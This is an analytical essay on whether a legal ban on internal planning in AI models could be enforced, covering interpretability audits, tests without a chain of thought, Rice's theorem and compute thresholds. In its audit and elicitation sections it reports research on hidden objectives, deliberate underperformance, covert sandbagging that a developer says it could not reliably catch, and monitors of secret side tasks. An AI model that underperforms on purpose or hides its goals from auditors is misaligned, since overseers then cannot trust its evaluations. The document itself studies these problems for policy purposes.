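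Some audits succeeded. One model argued against AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model, in 8 with a tool that splits activations into labelled features, and in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations. Sheshadri and colleagues recount an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

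How much would a clean result at these rates be worth? Suppose that half of all similar models plan, that a test misses a share $m$ of the planners, and that it never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then plans with probability

$$\frac{0.5\,m}{0.5\,m + 0.5} = \frac{m}{m + 1}$$

The result is about 30% with AuditBench's best tool, where $m$ is 0.42, and about 44% with the average for the hardest group, where $m$ is 0.78. Passing the test would have lowered the probability from 50%, but not enough to count as a certificate.

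These rates might not apply to planning. The agent was a small model with a limited budget, and a better one would probably find more. But most of the other differences made the agent's task easier than an inspector's. The agent knew that someone had planted a behaviour, and it only had to describe what the model does. An inspector looking for a planning function has to describe how the model works and can't assume there is anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely during training.

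### Tools that put activations into words

The newest tools may remove one of the main obstacles, which is having to guess in advance how a plan is stored. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, so an inspector could ask whether the model is comparing several courses of action. The method in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs no question. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are rewarded when the result is close to the original. Both tools have done well in auditing exercises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents equipped with their tool outperformed the alternatives in auditing an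 intentionally misaligned model.

But a fluent description can be false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that natural language autoencoders produce verifiably false claims about the text the model has just read, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. These errors are easy to catch by comparing the claims with the text, but there is nothing to compare with a claim that the model is weighing three options.

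Omissions are a greater concern when certifying that a model does not plan. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in the activations and the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot for planning would report no planning in any model, including those that plan. Natural language autoencoders can also miss information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that they are trained mainly to recover individual activations, and proposes richer feedback to reward information that this training misses. A comparison between plans may be spread over several layers and tokens, as the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B was spread over five attention heads, so an accurate description of each activation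 could still omit the comparison.

The most discouraging evidence concerns behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd things that models do in response to realistic prompts and tested what causes them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two variables were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it misread the program once in 30 attempts. They then asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled features.

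None of the three tools improved the predictions. This was true for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it did not change when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better settings. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the autoencoder's output in 0.6% of cases. A planning function is by definition a causal link, since the values have to determine the output. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow interventions, which would have given the answer away, so their results are not evidence against using these tools to suggest where to intervene, which may be their best use in an inspection.

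### A stated detection limit

A defender of the clause can reply that this sets the standard too high. No laboratory certifies that a lettuce contains no pesticide. It adds known amounts of the pesticide to clean samples, finds the smallest amount its method reliably detects, and reports "not detected" above that limit. Regulators accept such reports every day. They could accept a report like this one about a model:

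> The inspector applied the tests in Schedule 1 to 60 reference networks that plan routes of three or more steps and found the plan in all 60. The inspector applied the same tests to the Model and found no plan.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty. It puts some content in the blank schedule, and both sides could check all of it. It would also encourage developers to pay for better reference networks and tests, because a lower detection limit would make their models easier to sell.

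The comparison with chemistry is weaker in other ways. A pesticide molecule is the same in a lettuce as in a laboratory sample, so a method that detects it in one will detect it in the other. But two networks can store plans in entirely different ways, so 60 successes on route planners are little evidence that a method will work on a model that plans a negotiation. The limit for a pesticide is also an amount, and toxicologists can often say that smaller amounts do no harm. Nobody has a comparable scale for planning, and a plan the test misses may be long and important but stored in an unfamiliar form.

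Developers can also train a model until it passes the test. AuditBench shows how much this matters even when the training targets only what a model admits in conversation. A regulator could keep some of the tests secret and forbid developers to train against the rest, using training records to help enforce that rule.

So the third step of the argument, that no inspection can show a model does none of the forbidden planning, holds for interpretability in 2026. A detection limit lets the parties settle for a narrower finding about listed kinds of plan. This may be enough for a warranty between two companies, where the worst outcome is a refund. But the plans outside the list matter most for a statute meant to prevent a model from pursuing a goal that nobody chose, and an inspector can report only that nobody has tested for them.

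## Testing for planning from the outside

A tester who only sets a model tasks and marks the answers doesn't need access to its activations or a theory of how it stores plans. Both redrafts of the specimen clause permit written reasoning, so the tester has to switch that off and see what the model can still do. A seller would hope for a certificate like this one:

> With written reasoning switched off, the Model fails tasks that require planning three or more steps ahead.

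Success in such a test counts against the seller only if the model could not have succeeded without planning, and failure counts in the seller's favour only if the model did as well as it could. Both conditions are in doubt for Rodríguez Salgado's mazes. Many of those that GPT-5.5 solved with reasoning off had few or no walls, and its failures might be partly due to trouble reading the pictures.

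### Task length without a chain of thought

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, estimates how long a task models can complete without a chain of thought, where the length of a task is the time it takes a person. The test suite includes arithmetic, exam questions, sudoku, chess puzzles and programming. The researchers had models answer immediately, corrected the scores for lucky guesses, and fitted a curve of this form:

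$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $s$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.5, $h$ was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to about an hour.

According to Rohan Subramani, who posted his own tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, such horizons had been doubling about once a year. From data up to April 2026, the *Think Fast* team predicted that they could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra came out that September, and the team's follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. ("No-CoT" means without chain of thought.)

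That estimate depends heavily on how the team handled a shortage of difficult tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets, and a curve fitted to too few failures is nearly flat. The 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no usable upper limit. The team then added ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets on which Astra's scores barely varied gave 9 minutes instead.

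A reader objected that Astra might well succeed on about half of real tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the data support only "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The team replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, but conceded that the suite needs longer tasks. The reader seems right about the upper limit, because it depends mostly on assumed failures.

A separate measurement gives a similar figure for mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model's training data included some of the problems.

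A horizon is also not a ceiling. With the imaginary tasks included, $h$ is 18.7 minutes and $s$ is 0.554. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, a little over three hours, the curve gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{0.554}} \approx 0.22$$

The team had assumed a success rate of zero for tasks of that length, so the curve fits its inputs poorly. It predicts an 80% success rate for Astra only on tasks of up to a minute and a half. A certificate that stated only one horizon would leave out the long tasks a model sometimes completes and the short ones it often fails.

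For the specimen clause, the mixture of tasks matters even more than the curve. Competition maths and sudoku make different demands on a model, and only some of the task sets involve anything like planning.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
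| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Psychologists test planning with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which one rearranges coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. Astra improved a lot on it, though the comparison between the models is a little loose because the team gave Astra a different prompt and one attempt per question, while GPT-5.5 had eight. Astra's horizon on the puzzle is still only 17 seconds, so reading "30 minutes" as half an hour of hidden planning overstates the result.

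### Chained arithmetic and its shortcuts

LatentMathBench, which appeared in a forum post in September 2026, shows how easily a test can measure something other than what its designer intended. It gives a model four variables and a list of operations to apply in order. One example starts with $a = 8$, $b = 9$, $c = 2$ and $d = 3$, and continues:

- $b = b - d$, which makes $b$ equal to 6
- $d = a + 1$, which makes $d$ equal to 9
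- $b = b - c$, which makes $b$ equal to 4
- $c = d - b$, which makes $c$ equal to 5

After about twenty such lines, the model must output only the final value of one variable. Later lines use the results of earlier ones, so the obvious way to get the answer is to work through them in order. The post's author told the models not to reason in writing and checked that OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens.

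Astra's 50% horizon, measured in steps rather than minutes, was roughly four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times that of GPT-4. But OpenAI says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The number of steps a model appears to complete is therefore a poor guide to how deep its computation is.

The author later found that Astra could predict some results without doing all the steps, particularly in long tests with a single variable. This can happen with whole-number division. Suppose a variable starts anywhere from 1 to 9 and the steps divide it by 3 twice, dropping remainders. Starting values from 1 to 8 end at 0, and 9 ends at 1, so a model that always answers "0" is right for eight of the nine starting values without doing any division.

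To block such tricks, the author wrote two new versions. One only swaps the contents of variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and "exclusive or", which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 6 is 110 and 3 is 011, so the result is 101, or 5. If one of the two numbers stays fixed, different values of the other always give different results, so the possibilities don't narrow to a few likely answers as they do under division.

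Every model scored lower on the new versions, and Astra's lead shrank to a factor of about three. Astra was still far ahead, which is reassuring for someone comparing models. But a certificate has to state how many steps a model can manage. Closing one loophole changed that number, and nobody can be sure that there are no other loopholes.

Even a perfect score on the revised test wouldn't show planning, because the prompt dictates every step and leaves the model nothing to choose. A model must be able to carry out several dependent steps to plan several moves ahead in one forward pass. The test measures that ability, but systems that don't plan, such as pocket calculators, have it too.

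Subramani's tests have the same limitation. He asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and identified the inventor through a chain of facts. When he described the inventor as the namesake of Belgrade's airport, Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Astra's score fell to 70% when he described the city only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, and to 20% when the model also had to work out the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol scored zero on both longer versions.

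Subramani wrote many of the 24 questions himself, so those are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data. He grants that Astra might answer some questions without going through every link, but thinks this is unlikely for most. These are good reasons to believe that Astra can retrieve and combine several facts before it writes anything, but combining facts about rivers and airports doesn't involve comparing courses of action.

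Shortcuts are common well beyond arithmetic. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that language models frequently skip intermediate steps, either because they have learned a direct association between the question and the answer or because they exploit surface patterns. A model can also combine methods in a single answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by calculation and partly with something like a lookup table, but then says it carried digits the way schools teach. Asking a model how it solved a task therefore won't settle whether it planned.

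Tests that let a model take actions have a further weakness, because the model may bypass the task. AISI reports that every model it tested for this kind of cheating attempted it.

### A route-finding test without shortcuts

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) is the most careful attempt to design a task that only a planner could pass. It uses a star-shaped network of points with several equally long branches running out from the centre. The model is given a jumbled list of connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and must name the first point on the path from the centre to that endpoint.

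In a star with two branches, centre–A–B–C and centre–D–E–F, a model asked for the first step from the centre to F has to answer D. A and D have the same number of connections and lead equally far, so the model can tell them apart only by tracing the connections along a whole branch. Random guessing would be right half the time, so Xu and colleagues count a model as capable at a given branch length only if it beats guessing by a margin that would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tests.

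GPT-5.4 solved branches of up to five steps without examples and seven with them. A network of 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved branches of up to three steps. Much larger models could handle more branches, but not much longer ones. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their route, the models solved branches of twenty steps after 20 training updates, so the difficulty lay in finding the route without writing it out.

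These results are the closest thing available to the seller's certificate, but they have two problems. The first is that they are out of date, because Xu and colleagues didn't test Astra. They expected that the limit would not disappear suddenly in stronger models, but Astra has since scored 100% on the lookup task in the *Think Fast* suite, even on chains of ten links, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% overall. Following a chain of links is much of what the star task requires, so Astra might well exceed seven steps.

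The other problem is that the successful method may not be planning as the redrafted statute defines it. In the small network, attention concentrated along the route between the destination and the centre, which suggests that the network worked backwards: F comes after E, E comes after D, so the answer is D. This method traces a single path, whereas the statute requires a system to represent two alternatives and assign values to them. Xu and colleagues reasonably call the method planning because the model looks ahead before it answers, but a developer's lawyer could just as reasonably call it looking up a chain of names. The score would support both descriptions equally well.

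### Why failure doesn't show inability

Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and small changes in method can make a large difference. *Think Fast* adopted a new prompt for Astra because the model performed better with it when it wasn't writing out its reasoning. The prompt includes the words "Do not plan, do not verify, do not reconsider, do not use scratch space". This reads like the specimen clause rewritten as an instruction, but *Think Fast* used it to find out how much hidden work the model could do.

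Meaningless text can help as well. Researchers add "filler tokens", such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 500, which carry no information about the problem but give the network extra positions for calculation. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 percentage points, but counting to 10 lowered its score on a set of numerical questions about scheming by 14 points. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped the open models it studied when it came between the question and the answer, but had no effect when it came before the question.

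The kind of filler also affects the result. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that got 90.6% of multiplication problems right after ten worked examples. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy slightly, while the names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it almost to zero. A tester who used only fruit names could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't multiply.

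Training makes an even bigger difference. When Xu and colleagues trained language models directly on branches of six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing. Models trained on branches of up to five steps did beat guessing at those longer lengths. Training directly on the longer tasks probably fails because they reward a model only when it gets the whole method right, so it has no partial success to build on. In earlier work, Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on a mix of easy and hard problems, and the networks then handled at least 15 steps in one forward pass. A seller could therefore train a model on eight-step tasks and honestly report that even special training had produced no planning, while a buyer with a better training schedule would find the opposite.

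OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model might do, because further prompting, training or supporting software could bring out more. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly.

An outside tester may be unable to run the right test. Anthropic's systems blocked LatentMathBench's test requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as apparent violations of the company's terms of service. Testers also depend on the developer for the count of reasoning tokens. A buyer who wants a behavioural certificate should therefore secure the right to run such tests, to fine-tune a copy of the model, and to check that reasoning is turned off.

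### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose that these problems are solved and the buyer has a test that gives a positive result whenever the model plans. The buyer runs it on 3,000 inputs and gets no positives. The formula that limited an inspection method's miss rate also limits the share $p$ of inputs on which the model plans. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

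This is useful, but far from "never". A service that handles a million requests a day could stay within the limit and still plan during about a thousand of them.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only a share $d$ of the cases in which the model plans, the 3,000 clean results limit $p \times d$, rather than $p$, to 0.1%. If $d$ is one in ten, the model could be planning for 1% of inputs. Nobody knows $d$ for a large model, for the same reason that nobody knows the miss rate of the interpretability methods.

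The trials must also be independent draws from the inputs the buyer cares about. If three thousand mazes from one generator all share a quirk, they may be little more informative than a few dozen. The buyer would also learn almost nothing from mazes about how the model behaves in a negotiation. Users and attackers will produce inputs that no sample contains. For example, a model might plan only after a particular phrase, which random sampling would almost certainly miss.

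Testing every input is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs that are exactly ten tokens long is

$$(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}$$

A tester who had tried a billion ten-token inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly one in $10^{23}$ of the possible inputs of that length. Ten tokens is about the length of a short sentence, and people routinely give models whole documents.

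### Rice's theorem

Some people cite a mathematical result to argue that the ban is unenforceable in principle. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a program's input–output behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever outputs the number 7.

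The proof shows that such a checker could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, a problem Alan Turing had already shown to be unsolvable. For any program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that runs $P$ silently and, if $P$ stops, outputs 7. Then $Q$ outputs 7 exactly when $P$ stops. A checker that worked on every program would work on $Q$, so we could use it to determine whether $P$ stops. Since no procedure can do this for all programs, the checker cannot exist.

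Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can enforce the specimen clause, because the theorem concerns what programs compute and the clause concerns how a model computes it. A tic-tac-toe lookup table and a program that searches can give the same output for every input, but the clause treats them differently. Some questions about how a program works are very easy to answer, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, while others are very hard, and the theorem doesn't show which kind the question of planning is.

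It also covers arbitrary programs, including ones that run forever, whereas a forward pass performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. Given a maximum input length, one could in principle answer questions about the network's input–output behaviour by running it on every possible input and recording the outputs. In practice, running all $10^{50}$ inputs is infeasible.

The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about a particular network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 artificial neurons. The proofs covered every input in a specified range without testing them one at a time. But they concerned the networks' outputs, and current language models are vastly larger, so the method would have to be adapted and scaled up before it could certify that a model doesn't plan.

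### Banning the ability instead

A defender of the ban can accept all this and change the rule. If a test measures what a model can do without written reasoning, the law could limit that ability directly and drop the question of mechanism. A clause based on the star-shaped routes might read:

> A developer must not supply a covered model if, with written reasoning switched off, the model chooses the correct branch in more than half of the regulator's tasks that have ten branches and at least eight steps.

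A court could apply this rule without deciding what planning is. A lookup table that passed the tasks would be as illegal as a search, and it would no longer matter whether working backwards counts as planning. The regulator would only need to show a high score, and the developer would not have to prove that billions of weights contain no search procedure.

An ability limit would also aim to keep models dependent on writing down long plans, so that a monitor has a chance to read them. Xu and colleagues argue for monitoring chains of thought because of this dependence. OpenAI found some support for their argument by asking Astra to solve maths problems secretly while programming. It chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that could see the model's reasoning and actions always noticed.

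But the clause would no longer be a ban on internal planning. It would let a model plan seven steps ahead as often as needed, and a model that plans very well in negotiations could pass if it is poor at star-shaped routes. A broader limit, on the overall time horizon, would catch more planners but also much that nobody wants to forbid. Without written reasoning, Astra scores 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, up from 64% for GPT-5.5, but a model that knows more chemistry isn't necessarily a better planner.

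The law would also have to specify the method of analysis. Under a one-hour limit, Astra would be illegal by the direct fit, which gives 2.5 hours, but legal by the adjusted figure of 19 minutes. The 80% horizon varies less, from 60 seconds without the imaginary tasks to 90 seconds with them. This makes it better suited to a contract, but it measures what a model does reliably, and a dangerous plan may cause harm even if it succeeds only once.

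The test would need rules for elicitation, because training can increase the number of steps a model manages. GPT-4o manages four steps as supplied and five after training on routes of that length, and the best fine-tuned models in the study do better than guessing at eight steps. The clause would have to specify whether "a covered model" means the product as sold or any version a customer could make with a few days of training. The test would also need a rule for doubtful results. In its tests for biological risk, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On one set of questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. A regulator could treat missing or evasive answers the same way.

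The hardest problem would be that a limit on ability changes developers' incentives. Developers normally want high scores and spend money finding prompts and training methods that produce them. Under a limit, they would want low scores on the regulator's tasks. One developer might remove the ability while another just trained its model to do badly on those tasks, and the two models could get identical results.

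## Training-compute thresholds as a substitute

A developer can train a model to fail a planning test, but it can't as easily hide thousands of chips running for months. This is one reason legislators have mostly identified large AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Training compute is therefore the obvious first candidate for step 4 of the argument, which says that a rule must attach to a measurable stand-in for internal planning.

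### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. For a language model, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers that it chooses before training starts, the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Each token requires about two operations per weight for the network to process it, and about four more to compute the weight adjustments for gradient descent. Osogami applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and gets roughly $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Meta's own figure is $3.8 \times 10^{25}$.

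A second estimate starts from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their rated speed. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 A100s would take about 13 weeks to reach $10^{25}$ operations.

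An auditor can compare the two estimates without interpreting the model's activations. The first requires the developer's records of the model and its data, while the second requires only chip-hours, which a cloud company already has for billing. Heim and Koessler point out that the cloud company can confirm the chip-hours without seeing the model's design or its training data.

The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside company keeps the records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also warns that a developer could split a training run into smaller jobs, each within a limit on cluster size. A regulator that can't link jobs across time and clusters might not notice.

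A threshold must also specify which training counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that, and rarely more than 14%, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The argument that later training is too small to matter is weaker now that developers rely much more on reinforcement learning. The choice can decide whether the law applies to a model just below a threshold, though it makes no difference for a model ten times over.

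### What the thresholds trigger

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider may include in the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification. Proof that a model never plans could support such arguments but wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model can pose a systemic risk without planning.

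The Commission can also designate a model below the $10^{25}$ threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the Commission can also change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used the same threshold. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses $10^{26}$.

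| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack | Duties apply since August 2025; under the Act's timetable, the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
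| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than $10^{26}$ operations, with the same revenue test for large developers | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws prohibits training a model above the threshold. SB 53 comes closest to addressing the worry behind the specimen clause, because it requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company is using it internally. This requirement applies whether or not the model would compare plans to do so.

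### The dispute of 2024

Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look. Models of a given design predict their data better when trained with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Better prediction tends to go with greater capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm. With the same algorithms, a developer can't cut training compute without making the model worse overall, whereas it can deliberately lower the model's score on a single benchmark. A threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a run of $10^{25}$ operations and about $70 million for $10^{26}$.

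Heim and Koessler also called compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because all three links are imperfect. As an invented example, if each correlation were 0.9 and each quantity depended only on the one before it, compute and risk would have a correlation of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. They would therefore use compute to select which models to examine, and base the developer's required safety measures on the results. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, without assuming that passing this threshold makes a platform dangerous.

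Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). According to Osogami, she wanted thresholds to change as data, training methods and architecture improved, and wanted developers to test for specific risks. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds.

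Both sides wanted tests of the model itself, so their positions were closer than they sound. Heim and Koessler seem right that a crude measure can still be a sensible way to choose whom to inspect. But they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and Hooker's warning about the speed of change has held up better.

### Longer thinking and cheaper training

The biggest change is in the computation a model does after training, while it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for it. If a model trained with $C$ operations uses $k$ times the normal amount of computation on a task, its performance is roughly that of a model trained with

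$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times k^{0.7}$$

A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform like one trained with $10^{24} \times 10^{2.8} \approx 6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much compute to answer each question. That is above the American thresholds too. Ord cautions that many methods of using extra compute at inference stop helping after a while, and that the gains are largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

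DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, reasons at length in writing, but training its base model took only about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold. The base model uses about 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the $6ND$ formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

Ord thinks that adding the computation done while answering to the training total would cause serious problems, because the same weights would be legal for a customer who wants quick answers and illegal for one who lets them run overnight. The law would then regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself. He suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that this makes the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

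How the specimen clause applies depends on where the extra computation happens. Much of it goes into written reasoning, which the narrowest reading of the clause allows and a monitor can read. But developers can also train the results of long reasoning back into a model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. The network played 25,000 games against itself with the help of an outside tree search, then learned to predict the moves it had chosen with that help. This process was repeated many times, and each round moved some of what the search found into the weights. As with the chess imitator, counting operations can't show whether the network now searches internally or has only learned to recognize good moves.

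Two trends also give opposing reasons to change the threshold. The first is that training is becoming more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, a model that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2024 would take about $10^{24}$ in 2026, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. The second is that the number of models above any fixed threshold is growing. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 above $10^{25}$ at the end of 2024 and knew of none above $10^{26}$. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 above $10^{25}$ and 81 above $10^{26}$ by the end of 2028, and warns that governments may struggle to supervise so many, which is an argument for raising the threshold.

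### A planner trained in two hours

The Sokoban network that extends routes and suppresses the weaker ones is a good test of how well compute tracks planning, because researchers have documented both its planning and its training. Taufeeque and colleagues report 1,285,125 weights and 2,002,944,000 training steps, each one move in the game. Putting these numbers into $6ND$ gives $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

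That is too low, because the formula assumes that the network uses each weight once per input. About 820,000 of the weights belong to the final stage, which converts the plan into a move and runs once. The network applies nearly all the other 465,000 at each of the board's 100 squares, and does so three times before every move. Choosing one move therefore takes about

$$2 \times (465{,}000 \times 100 \times 3 + 820{,}000) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{8}$$

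operations. Learning from the move costs about three times as much again, for a total of $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ per step. Over two billion steps, this comes to about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about five million to bring the network up to the EU threshold. A single A100 at its rated speed would perform that many operations in two hours.

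The planning also appeared early. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how many more levels the network solved when it had extra time to compute before its first move. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, when training had used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP. A threshold low enough to cover this network would also cover a great deal of student coursework.

A defender of thresholds can fairly reply that the law is right to ignore a network that pushes boxes, because nobody is afraid of it. But as far as anyone can tell, training compute doesn't separate language models that plan from those that don't, either. The table lists the results of Ma and Rui's rhyming experiments alongside training-compute estimates from the $6ND$ formula, which use the developers' published token counts.

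| Model | Estimated training compute | What the model does with the coming rhyme at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Holds information about it and uses it |
| Llama-3.1-70B | $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Holds information about it but hardly uses it |
| Qwen3-32B | $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Holds information about it but hardly uses it |

All three models fall below the EU threshold, and the only one that meets the causal test for planning took the least compute to train. A regulator who prioritized models by training compute would therefore have started with one that does not meet the test. Three models and one kind of task are far too few to show that planning declines with compute.

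There is a theoretical reason not to expect a close link. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy formula, a network that searches gets $(P - f(x))/N + x$ bits of optimization in each situation, and a network that doesn't gets $P/N$. The advantage of searching is the difference between the two:

$$x - \frac{f(x)}{N}$$

Once the training procedure's total power, $P$, is large enough to find a searching network at all, raising it further makes no difference to whether search is favoured. A larger $N$, the variety of situations, does favour search. With the numbers used earlier, search is favoured for 1,000 situations but not for 10, whether $P$ is a thousand or a million. In practice, large training runs usually involve more varied data, so compute may still be loosely related to planning, but the toy model gives no reason to treat compute as the cause.

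### Above the threshold without planning

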